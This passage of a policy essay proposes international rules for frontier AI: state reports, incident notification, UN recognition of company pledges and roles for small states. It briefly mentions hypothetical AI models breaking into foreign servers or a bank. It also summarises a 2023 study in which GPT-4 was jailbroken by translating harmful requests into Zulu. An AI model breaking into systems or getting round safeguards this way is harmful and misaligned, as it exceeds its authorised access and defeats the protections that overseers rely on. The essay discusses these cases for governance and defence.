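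The OECD (2026) launched a second version on 28 May 2026. It is simpler and more structured, covers newer technology such as AI agents, and has different questions for model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI. More than 50 organisations have pledged to complete it. Only five of them signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others include the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school. The update was meant to attract smaller organisations and appears to be doing so, but that does little for the oversight of frontier AI. The launch list did not include Google, Anthropic or any of the Chinese frontier developers, though Google and Anthropic can still report.

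The process may also be losing political attention. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders' texts from June 2026, issued less than three weeks after the launch, did not mention the process.

A state report would overlap with the Hiroshima reports wherever it described a company's own risk management. The simplest solution is for the government to link to the company's report. The government can then add information that a company reporting voluntarily is unlikely to provide. It can name developers that have published nothing, say what officials found when they inspected the others, and report incidents that a company would prefer not to mention. Other governments can also hold a state accountable for its answers. If DeepSeek ignores the OECD's questionnaire, it faces no consequences, but other governments could ask China about DeepSeek.

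### Designing the report

The form should be short, with mostly factual questions. For each developer, the state would give its name, the date and version of its current framework, the models it released that year, what the authority inspected or tested, and the number of serious incidents. The state would also list its relevant laws and the number of staff who can evaluate a model. CBW Events describes a trade-off that biological weapons negotiators have never resolved: an easier form gets more replies but may provide less information, and a more demanding one may discourage governments from replying. With only six host states, all of them used to writing such reports, an AI form can be fairly demanding.

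The parties must also be able to change the questions. Negotiators last made major changes to the biological forms in 1991, and some of the questions now matter less because dangerous research no longer needs a large laboratory. Any change requires consensus. In August 2026, Russia was still pressing the other parties to consider its proposal on military laboratories abroad, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Some of Shearer and colleagues' interviewees thought that proposal was politically motivated. An AI treaty could let two thirds of the parties revise the questions each year, so that one government could not keep an outdated form in place.

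States should report every year, because a three-year cycle would be too slow for AI. Anthropic published four versions of its framework in about three months of 2026, and most of the models in a three-year-old report would be obsolete. The nuclear timetable also leaves more than seven months between the deadline for reports and the meeting, but three months would be enough for six reports. States could submit reports by 1 February, questions by 1 March and answers by 1 April, and meet soon afterwards. They could meet alongside the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, if the General Assembly extends the Dialogue beyond 2027.

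Governments will want to keep some information confidential, and sometimes they will be right, because a description of how a model got around its safeguards could help others repeat it. But if each state can restrict its whole report, many will. The nuclear convention now has a better default, under which reports go online 90 days after the review meeting unless the country objects. When the 2026 meeting opened, only twelve reports were on the convention's public website, and Canada and France were the only AI host states represented. An AI agreement could make the main report public from the start and allow a confidential annex for security details and open investigations. Developers' names, the existence of their frameworks and the number of inspections should never go into the annex, since none of these would help an attacker.

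The choice of reviewers is more political. If only host states reviewed one another, the United States and China would dominate the process, and they might attack each other's reports or quietly agree not to ask difficult questions. States without frontier developers should therefore take part in the reviews too, as countries without power plants already do in the nuclear groups. A small secretariat should be explicitly authorized to compare the reports with public sources and point out contradictions, which the biological support unit is not allowed to do. Reviewers should be able to publish their conclusions without the consent of the state under review, as long as they publish its reply alongside them.

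The text must specify what happens when a report is missing or empty. A reminder and a public list of late reports would cost almost nothing. If a state still sent nothing, the secretariat could write a substitute from company websites, court records and news reports, and the review would go ahead. Several UN human rights committees already examine governments that have failed to report. Governments would then have a reason to file, if only to correct the secretariat's version. To discourage empty answers, the form should omit the "nothing new to declare" box found on the Biological Weapons Convention forms. A state that left a question blank would have to say whether it did not know the answer, could not find it out or did not want to disclose it.

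### Incidents that can't wait a year

An annual report would come too late to help a country whose hospitals are being attacked with a stolen model. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states agreed a separate convention on nuclear accidents, which requires a country to notify others without delay if radiation could cross its borders, but nothing comparable exists for AI.

There is some international interest in sharing reports of AI incidents. In February 2026, Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, described a planned common framework for reporting them and suggested that it could grow into an international response centre, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that G7 leaders also discussed incident sharing in June.

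The hardest part is deciding which incidents states should report. California's definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow to copy because it can miss break-ins that hurt nobody. A definition for use between states should include unauthorised access to outside systems, theft of model weights and any case in which a developer lost control of a model, whether or not it caused damage.

The duty could have two stages. Within 72 hours of learning of an incident, the host state would share what it knew with any government whose territory or citizens the incident might affect. Within 30 days, it would send all parties a short account of the cause and the remedy, without details that would help an attacker. A host state that gives developers longer than 72 hours to report, as California does, would have to shorten that period or count its own 72 hours from the developer's report.

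Companies may be reluctant to report near misses if doing so exposes them to lawsuits. Digital Watch's summary of the February discussion includes a compromise that would protect them from legal or commercial penalties when they share such cases. This protection makes sense when a company finds and reports a fault before anyone is harmed. It should not cover a company that hid an incident or ignored the same warning twice.

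### An example: the report from Arvenia

Suppose an invented host state, Arvenia, has three frontier developers. Its first report might look like this:

> **Arvenia: report on frontier developers for 2027.** No law requires a safety framework, but a bill is before parliament. The Office for Advanced Computing has six staff, two of whom can test models, and it needs a company's consent to inspect it. Alder AI published version 4 of its framework in March, with reasons for each change, and released three models. The office visited Alder for two days and tested one of them. Alder had one serious incident, in August, when a model under test entered a foreign company's servers. It informed the office nine days later. Birch Systems released four models and has not changed its framework since publishing version 1 in 2025. The office read the framework but did not visit, and no incidents were reported.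 The state-owned Cedar Institute released one model and has published no framework. The office asked for a draft in June and received no reply, and it has no information on incidents at Cedar. A one-page confidential annex covers the Alder incident.

This is a fairly honest report. It admits that Cedar has no framework and that the office's powers are weak. A reviewing state could still ask a lot about it:

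1. The government owns Cedar. Which minister could order it to publish a framework, and has that minister done so?
2. Does "no information" mean that Cedar had no incidents, or that nobody at the office asked?
3. Birch has released four models under a framework from 2025. Do its thresholds cover what those models can do?
4. How would the office find out about an incident at Birch if the company chose not to report it?
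5. Who picked the Alder model that the office tested, and was it the most capable of the three?
6. When did Arvenia inform the government of the country where the servers were?
7. Can two people test eight new models a year?

Suppose Arvenia replies that its science minister will instruct Cedar to publish a framework by 30 June 2028. The reviewers record the promise and its date. If Cedar still has no framework in the next report, Arvenia has not broken its reporting duty, but it has to explain why the minister failed to get a government-owned institute to publish one. Journalists and opposition politicians in Arvenia can also ask for an explanation.

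The sixth question may be the most uncomfortable. If Arvenia told nobody, it has broken the separate duty to notify other states of incidents.

### Does reporting lead to action or replace it?

Supporters of reporting argue that it gets governments and companies into useful habits, and there is some evidence for this. Delegations told Shearer and colleagues that gathering information for the biological declarations helped them understand their own laboratories and laws, and find gaps in them. CBW Events adds that the work brings together ministries that otherwise do not discuss the subject. Companies in the Hiroshima process also reported better internal coordination, according to *Reporting Framework*, a page from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. All of this evidence comes from participants, who may have wanted to justify the effort. But the claim is plausible, particularly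 for a government that has never listed its frontier developers.

The opposing argument is that a report lets a government look active while it does nothing. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned at the February 2026 discussion that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. A reporting duty would not create that agency. A host state could report every year that it still has no framework, and the other states might eventually stop asking.

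The Biological Weapons Convention gives this worry some support, since it still has no verification system almost forty years after the first declarations. But the declarations are probably not to blame, because states did try to negotiate a binding protocol in the 1990s, and the talks collapsed in 2001 for other reasons. Governments still disagree about whether voluntary transparency distracts from verification or helps prepare for it.

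A more serious difficulty is that peer reviewers need a standard to measure a country against. The nuclear convention requires its parties to have safety laws and a regulator, so reviewers can ask whether a country has met those duties. If Arvenia had only a duty to report, it could answer every question about its missing law by saying that it never promised to have one. Reviewers could hold it only to the companies' Seoul commitments and the government's own past statements.

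Reporting is therefore worth adopting by itself only if states cannot agree on more, and the agreement should set a date for reconsidering it. After three annual rounds, the parties would have comparable records of which developers had frameworks, which authorities had inspected them and how often incidents crossed borders. The agreement could require the parties to vote then on whether to add a duty to legislate. A government that opposed the duty would have to argue its case to parties that had three years of its own reports.

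## Having the United Nations recognise company pledges

A UN body could recognise the pledges that companies have already made by mentioning, praising or recording them. This would require less of governments than a duty to legislate or report, and the General Assembly could do it in one resolution by simple majority. The effect would depend largely on the wording, which could range from a neutral mention of the Seoul commitments to the creation of a public register where companies file pledges and report their progress.

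### Four grades of recognition

In the weakest form of recognition, the UN General Assembly "takes note of" the Seoul commitments. The Assembly's *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”*, adopted on 7 September 2001, defines both as "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval".

Many governments have already taken note of company pledges outside the UN. In the Seoul Declaration, which the UK government published, the leaders of ten countries, including the United States, and the European Union "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments". China did not sign that declaration, but it signed the statement from the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. In that text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, a larger group of states "note the voluntary commitments launched there". If the Assembly also merely noted the pledges, it would add more countries and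 little else. Singling out one promise could even do some harm. According to training slides from UNITAR, the UN's training institute, taking note of a whole report may be neutral, while taking note of a paragraph may convey disagreement.

The next grade is to "welcome" or "endorse" the commitments. Endorsing them means approving their content, while welcoming them may only mean approving of the companies' decision to make them. In either case, the drafter should cite the text by its date, 21 May 2024. Without the date, someone could argue that the Assembly had also approved later changes, since companies' approaches "may evolve".

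The Assembly could also annex the commitments, printing their full text at the end of the resolution. This would fix one version in the UN's six official languages, but would not by itself show approval. In December 2001 the Assembly annexed articles on state responsibility written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, but merely took note of them. Courts have since cited those articles hundreds of times, mainly because lawyers respect the Commission's work and think much of it reflects existing law, advantages the Seoul commitments lack.

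Annexing the pledges would also tempt delegations to edit them. If they strengthened paragraph IV, the annex would contain something the companies had not promised. It may be easier to negotiate a new annex from the start. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a UN roadmap with several annexes. The first would be a framework for evaluating frontier AI, with shared risk categories and minimum transparency requirements.

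A register is the most ambitious grade of recognition and the only one that needs staff. Companies would file their pledges with the UN and update them every year, so anyone could see which companies had stopped. According to the UNITAR slides, a resolution that "requests the Secretary-General to" do something may have to be costed, so states could also reject the register because of its budget.

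| Grade | For companies | For states | In a later legal dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes note | No change | They acknowledge that the text exists | Shows only that states knew about it |
| Welcomes or endorses | They can advertise UN approval, and critics can quote it back at them | They will find it harder to call the promises unreasonable | Some evidence of what a careful developer does, especially with "endorses" |
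| Annexes | The UN version stays the same if they change their policies | They have an agreed wording to copy into national law | Easier to cite, but the verb still matters |
| Register | They make dated statements of their own, or are visibly absent | They pay for a secretariat and can see which of their developers are missing | A specific claim to compare with what the company did |

None of the four would do much to create customary international law, because company conduct does not count as state practice, as the International Law Commission concluded in 2018. A state that endorses a company's promise to publish a safety framework says nothing about its own duties unless the resolution also includes a sentence about states.

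National courts are a more promising route. A judge deciding whether a developer was careless could use an endorsed text as a guide to what careful developers do. Many countries also penalise companies for misleading customers or investors, and a dated entry in a register would be better evidence than a general promise from 2024.

### The proposal for a common baseline

Paula Bogantes Zamora and Rebecca Finlay led the safety discussions at the first Global Dialogue. Bogantes Zamora is Costa Rica's science and technology minister, and Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies founded in 2016. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), published in Fortune on 21 September, they call on the UN to go beyond the Seoul text and develop a "common reference baseline for safety". It would rest on human rights law and draw on the Seoul commitments,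 the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima code, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and technical standards. National governments could then see what minimum rules already exist and decide what to add.

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora had set out parts of this at the Dialogue in July, according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Finlay suggested that each future Dialogue measure progress against the baseline. She also announced a public platform where organisations can report their own progress. This is close to a register, but the Partnership on AI would run it rather than the United Nations. Bogantes Zamora said the world needs a common way to prove that companies and governments are following AI principles, and does not need more principles.

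Building on existing texts saves years of negotiation but limits what the baseline can contain. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, but none of the four texts they name requires this. Under the Seoul commitments, companies set their own thresholds and need only explain what role outsiders play. Negotiators would therefore have to start from scratch on the testing requirement, which is the most valuable part of the baseline.

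The texts may also be harder to combine than they look. Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys told the July session that his team had tried to use an AI model to map AI rules onto one another and had found it difficult. In an ISO standard, for example, "transparency" meant explainable models, while in the EU's AI Act it meant evidence such as system logs. Japan's delegate was more optimistic. His government is comparing the Hiroshima framework with one from ASEAN, the group of Southeast Asian states, and has found many more similarities than gaps. Both accounts can be true, since broad principles tend to agree even where detailed requirements differ. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates, one of the six likely host states, warned that a single standard could end up at the lowest common denominator.

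The proposal does not yet have the Dialogue's backing. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" from the summary by the July meeting's co-chairs: the promise and implications of AI, divides in capacity, human rights, and international cooperation. None of the four mentions a safety baseline or the Seoul commitments, though the fourth includes "greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives", which supporters could quote. Even an explicit mention would carry limited weight because, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes, governments do not negotiate the summary.

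The next opportunity is the May 2027 session. South Korea, whose ambassador is one of the co-chairs, co-hosted the Seoul summit and may want the commitments to last longer.

### Endorsement with duties for states: the Guiding Principles

In 2003 a UN expert body approved draft norms that would have placed human rights duties directly on companies. Business groups and many governments objected, and the following year the UN Commission on Human Rights declared that the draft had "no legal standing". The Secretary-General then appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, to find an approach governments could accept.

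After six years of research and consultation, Ruggie produced the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in June 2011. The first ten of the 31 principles cover states' duty to protect people from abuses by companies. The next fourteen cover companies' responsibility to respect human rights, partly by investigating the harm their business might cause. The last seven cover remedies for victims. The Principles create no new legal obligations, but the Council set up a working group of five experts and a yearly forum to promote them.

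Legislators later used these ideas. A French law of 2017 requires large companies to publish and carry out plans for preventing serious abuses, including by their suppliers. Germany followed in 2021 and the European Union in 2024. The Principles were probably not the main cause. The collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people in 2013, gave the French campaign much of its force. But the Principles gave legislators an agreed method to use once they decided to act. Legislators can also weaken such laws. In late 2025, EU negotiators agreed to restrict the European law to companies with over 5,000 employees, up from 1,000.

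In 2021 a Dutch court also relied on the Principles in deciding how much care Shell owed the public over climate change. It held that the Principles had such wide support that it did not matter whether Shell had accepted them. An appeal court later cancelled the specific emissions cut the first court had ordered, but agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. For AI, this is the most useful effect UN endorsement could have, because courts might use similar reasoning to apply the pledges to developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul text.

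The Seoul commitments could supply only the company part of such a text. States would have to write the part about themselves, and someone would have to work out remedies for victims. Some human rights groups would rather start from the Guiding Principles. Participants at a 180-person meeting in Geneva on 8 July 2026 wanted negotiators to treat the Principles as "the framework to build on, rather than a parallel track", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). The Principles already apply to AI companies, but they don't cover capability thresholds or when to stop training a model.

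### Paired texts: the Montreux Document

Private security companies raised a similar problem in Iraq and Afghanistan, where armed contractors worked for foreign governments and it was often unclear who could discipline them. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross brought governments together, and in September 2008 seventeen of them, including the United States and China, agreed on the Montreux Document. It restates existing law and lists more than 70 good practices, but it creates no new obligations.

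The Montreux Document lists legal obligations and good practices separately for states that hire security companies, states where they operate and states where they are based. An AI text could do the same for states that buy frontier models, states that host training and states where developers have their headquarters. Switzerland had the Montreux Document circulated at the UN, which did not require the General Assembly to endorse it.

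Two years later, in November 2010, 58 companies signed an international code of conduct of their own, and by September 2013 more than 700 had signed. That month a new association, controlled jointly by companies, governments and civil society groups, took over supervision of the code. It certifies members, monitors their work and handles complaints. At the start 135 companies joined, fewer than a fifth of those that had signed. Some of the others may have closed or left the business, but the drop suggests that companies are more willing to sign a promise than to pay for someone to check it.

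Large customers and legislators gave companies a reason to join the association. The US State Department made membership a requirement for its main contract for protecting diplomats, and Swiss law requires security companies based in Switzerland that work abroad to sign the code. The system has little influence over companies that neither seek such contracts nor operate abroad from Switzerland. Russia does not support the Montreux Document, and the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary force, was never a member of the association.

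The Seoul commitments are already a company code, so governments could write the matching document for states and avoid the problem of delegations editing the companies' promises. An association would be harder to set up with about twenty frontier developers than with hundreds of security companies, because each developer would provide a large share of its income. The association would need government funding to be independent.

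### Direct pledges: the Global Compact

The UN has run a register of company pledges, the UN Global Compact, since 2000. To join, a company sends the Secretary-General a letter in which its chief executive supports ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Participating companies must report on their progress every year. More than 20,000 companies participate, which makes the Compact the largest scheme of its kind.

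The UN Global Compact eventually expels companies that fail to report. By the early 2010s, it had about 6,000 business participants and had expelled more than 2,000 others, nearly all for this reason. The rule keeps the list of participants reasonably accurate. But a company can comply by filing a flattering report, because the Compact does not routinely check whether reports are true.

Researchers disagree about whether members of the Compact behave better. Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash's *“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (2015) compared about 3,000 US companies between 2000 and 2010. Members improved on superficial measures but did worse than non-members on the more fundamental and expensive ones. ("Bluewashing" means using the UN's blue flag to improve a company's image.) A 2010 study of the world's largest companies, by Patrick Bernhagen and Neil Mitchell, linked membership with better human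 rights policies and performance. Companies choose whether to join, so neither result proves that the Compact changed their behaviour, but the American study gives reason to doubt that a register would work by itself.

In 2010 the UN's own Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews how UN bodies work, also criticised the weak entry criteria and lack of effective monitoring, which it concluded put the UN's reputation at risk.

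A register for frontier AI would be small enough for the UN to read every entry and compare it with the company's website and news reports. An analyst who spent a week on each filing could check 26 developers in half a year, but would need more than 380 years to check the Global Compact's 20,000 companies. To make these checks possible, each entry should include facts such as the date of the current framework, the reasons for its last change and the names of outside testers. The register should also list frontier developers that have filed nothing, unlike the Global Compact, which leaves out companies that never join.

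### The Paris Call: one text for governments and companies

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies tried another approach by signing the same text. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is his office's version of the text. The signers name the Seoul commitments among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for it.

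Accounts of who signed differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six governments, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. On either count, Canada and France are the only signatory states that are home to a signatory company. Five of the companies had signed the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The US Treasury Secretary joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

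Some of the promises go further than those made in Seoul. Developers commit to having ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to offering whistleblowers secure channels to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. The signers also agree to publish their evaluation findings, except for sensitive details, in a standard format and to create a public repository.

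Other passages are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation, but the sentence qualifies this three times, with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices". On incidents, the signers only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which means little in a country like Canada that has no such standards for frontier AI. Two of the governments, Finland and Norway, had asked for more in September, when their leaders joined a group of over 20 that called for mandatory safety testing and a possible UN-backed institution, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

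The French safety group CeSIA said that the Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair. The Call also has no deadlines, which would have been the easiest part to fix. The Seoul companies had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, so The Midas Project and others could say which companies were late. They cannot do this for the Paris repository because it has no deadline.

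The joint format also makes it unclear who is responsible for what, because many sentences begin with "we" or with "policy makers, researchers and developers". If the common evaluation framework never appears, governments and companies can blame each other. The Guiding Principles and the Montreux texts avoid this by setting out what each group is supposed to do.

### Does recognition strengthen weak promises?

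Critics of recognition can argue that it would lend the UN's authority to promises that the UN did not negotiate and cannot check. Several signatories still have no framework, and others have weakened theirs, yet all could describe their commitments as UN-endorsed. An industry lobbyist could also tell a parliament that stricter rules would depart from the international standard. The experience of the Global Compact suggests these worries are realistic.

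Endorsed texts have later fed into law, as the Guiding Principles did, and supporters can cite this in reply. But the Principles differ from the Seoul commitments in important ways. Ruggie wrote them for the UN after years of consultation, a third of them are about states, and the Council created a body to follow them up. Even then, the first major law took nearly six years. The Global Compact, the closer match for a collection of company pledges, has no similar record.

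Safety frameworks also probably do not need the UN's help to enter national law. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both appeared within a year and a half of the Seoul summit, without UN recognition. UN recognition could make more difference in countries that took no part in the summits, but most of those countries have no frontier developer to regulate.

Endorsing the Seoul text by itself therefore looks like a mistake. The Assembly could welcome the fact that companies made the commitments, withhold judgement on their frameworks and use the same resolution to create a register. An illustrative version might read:

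> The General Assembly,
>
> 1. *Welcomes* the decision of frontier developers to make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024, without judging whether any developer's safety framework is adequate;
>
> 2. *Calls upon* each host state to announce every year which of its frontier developers have published a safety framework;
>
> 3. *Requests* the Secretary-General to keep a public register of those frameworks and any changes to them, compare entries with public sources, and list frontier developers that have filed nothing in the past 12 months;
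>
> 4. *Affirms* that nothing in this resolution limits stricter national rules.

The second paragraph is a mild form of state reporting, and a government could ignore it without breaking the law. The third would have most of the effect. Companies would have to accept that the UN might publish contradictions between their filings and their conduct. Some would prefer not to file on those terms, and their names would then appear on the other list.

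The United States might oppose even this. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September that talks between countries about AI must not turn into "global governance". But the Assembly could outvote the United States, and American companies would not need their government's permission to file. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call although the US government did not. Chinese companies would probably be more reluctant to act without their government's approval.

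## Giving states without frontier developers a part

A duty to regulate frontier developers would require nothing today of 187 of the 193 UN members, since only six would be host states. The 187 may see a text that others wrote and that offers them nothing. The six worry that the rest could outvote them in the General Assembly and make rules that only the six would have to carry out. A drafter can ease both problems by giving the 187 useful work and something in return for it.

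### Who has taken part so far

A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives, while seven, all of them developed, belonged to every one, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. The 118 make up 61% of the UN's members.

Attendance has improved since then. The UN counted delegations from 163 countries at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, and Finlay and Bogantes Zamora put the number at 170. Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI, as reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But a government can attend a two-day meeting without joining anything or agreeing to any text, so the 2024 count, though two years old, is still the better measure of who helps to write the rules.

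Governments have become more interested in AI. During the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

### What governments have asked for

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal by national leaders. The text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

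1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

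The first request is oddly addressed to companies, which cannot make their own testing mandatory. A host state could do so by passing the kind of law described earlier. The other two requests matter more to states without a frontier developer, because they would give those states access to evaluators they do not have at home and a seat at the meeting when something alarming happens.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 states and the European Commission. Two of those states, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, host companies that signed the Seoul commitments, and together they would answer for only three of the twenty companies. The Commission's signature adds some weight because the Commission enforces the AI Act against Mistral AI, although France did not sign. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India had also not signed a day later, according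 to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Eleven of the 20 states were European, two were African (Kenya and South Africa), and none was in Latin America or the Caribbean. Global Issues reported that 32 states had signed by 20 November.

Three days later, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 delegates took part, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, called there for a multilateral risk management framework within a year. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that need help to apply it. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already told reporters that the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it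 to build up their own safety institutions.

The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. However, the summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, to give each country a basic level of computing power. Xinhua mentions no sum, deadline or donor. Finland had helped launch an appeal about control, but the main message its transport and communications ministry took from the summit was partly about sharing the benefits of AI more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

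This fits the consultations before the Geneva session of the Global Dialogue, in which governments ranked capacity-building first and most other groups chose safety. The two overlap less than summit speakers tend to suggest, because "capacity" can mean a computing cluster for local startups, which does nothing to check a frontier developer, or three people who know how to test a model. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, connected capacity to safety at Bridgetown when she said that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. A treaty on safety frameworks should therefore fund the testers and leave most of the startups' computing to development banks and other programmes, though this will disappoint some governments.

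Mottley also made the most specific demands. According to allAfrica, she agreed that a frontier laboratory whose AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank should have to pay for it, and that Barbados needs an emergency "kill switch" for the models it uses. She wanted the right to stop the service to be a condition of the sale. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could block access from Barbados at the government's request, as it can already block countries where it does not do business. Nobody has such a switch for a model whose weights people have downloaded.

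Small states may also need protection against losing a service they depend on. In June 2026, Anthropic turned off two models worldwide. A hospital in Bridgetown, Barbados, that had built its appointment system on one of them would have had no say in the decision and very little warning.

### Six things these states could do

| Role | Duty | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents seen in use | Name a contact point and pass on serious incidents within 72 hours | Warnings from other countries, including near misses |
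| Set conditions for buying | Buy frontier models for government use only from developers with a published framework | Better contract terms, including the right to stop the service |
| Supervise data centres | Make operators identify customers who rent a great deal of computing power | Early notice of a training run on the state's territory |
| Review host states' reports | Question at least one report a year | Answers about products its citizens use |
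| Test in local languages | Run an agreed set of tests and share the results | Evidence that can get faults fixed |
| Accept the host-state duty in advance | Have a law ready in case a developer arrives | Help in preparing it, and a say in what the duty requires |

The first role is valuable because accidents are not always first detected where they began. The outside world learned of the Chernobyl disaster after workers at a Swedish power plant detected radiation on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion and before the Soviet government had announced it. Similarly, a bank in Nairobi might notice before the developer does that an AI agent has entered the bank's systems.

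Many countries, however, have nobody to take the call. Gill, citing the World Bank's latest *World Development Report*, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most have none. The duty would have to be modest at first, requiring only one official with a telephone number, backed by a regional team that can investigate.

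Purchasing rules are quicker to introduce than market rules, because a finance ministry can often change its own contracts without a new law. President Emmanuel Macron went further than purchasing rules in a video message to Bridgetown, arguing that companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles to get access to markets. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call, more than at its launch two weeks earlier.

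One small country has little bargaining power, since a developer could stop selling there, but several countries buying together can have more. The Pan American Health Organization has bought vaccines jointly for its members since the late 1970s, and more than 40 countries and territories in the Americas, many of them tiny, now use the scheme. A Caribbean or Pacific group could buy AI services the same way and put Mottley's conditions into a single contract.

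A purchasing rule could also hurt the countries that adopt it. Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had no published framework in June 2026, all offer models that anyone can download. A ministry with a small budget may depend on one of these models, and the developer would lose little or no income if the ministry stopped using it. The rule should therefore apply to new contracts at once, but existing uses should get a transition period of a year or two.

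A few dozen states have large data centres or are planning them, and they would do most of the supervision. Operators would have to tell the government about any customer renting, say, a thousand Nvidia H100 chips for a month. At the efficiency assumed earlier, those chips would perform about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the suggested threshold for a frontier developer. The customer would need about nine more months to reach the threshold, which would give the government time to find out what the customer was doing. A customer with ten thousand chips would reach it in the first month, so operators should report orders of that size before the work begins. The state has its own reason to want this information, since the reserve rule suggested earlier could make it a host state.

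The nuclear safety convention is a precedent for reviewing reports, but many of its parties ask no written questions. An AI agreement could avoid this by assigning three states without a frontier developer, in rotation, to review each host state's report. Six reports a year would create 18 reviewer places.

Testing AI systems in local languages is the role to which these states bring something the host states lack. In a brief on capacity-building published the day before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's scientific panel recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages to show where the systems fall short or are unsafe. Models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

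Such gaps can endanger people who do not speak the language. In the 2023 paper *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach at Brown University put 520 harmful requests to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It gave useful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but to 53% when the researchers translated them into Zulu with Google Translate. Developers have improved their safeguards since, but anyone with a web browser could use the method at the time. A South African institute that finds a gap like this also protects users in the United States, which is a good argument for getting host states to pay for its work.

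### Accepting the duty before it applies

If only the six current host states had to regulate developers, a company that disliked the rules could move to a seventh. The other states can close this gap by accepting the host-state duty in advance, to take effect if a frontier developer moves there or a local company becomes one.

Nuclear law has a similar arrangement. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Since 1971, those with very little nuclear material have been able to sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the detailed rules until they acquire more. This spared many small countries pointless paperwork, but the original version gave the IAEA hardly any means of checking whether a country still qualified. In 2005 the agency's board changed the standard text to require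 states to give an initial report on their material, announce a new facility as soon as they decide to build it, and allow inspections. States with the old protocol had to agree to the change one by one, and some took well over a decade.

An AI agreement should include the notification rule from the beginning. It also needs a shorter deadline than the 18 months suggested for current host states, or a developer could move and train a model or two while the new host drafted its law. An illustrative clause might read:

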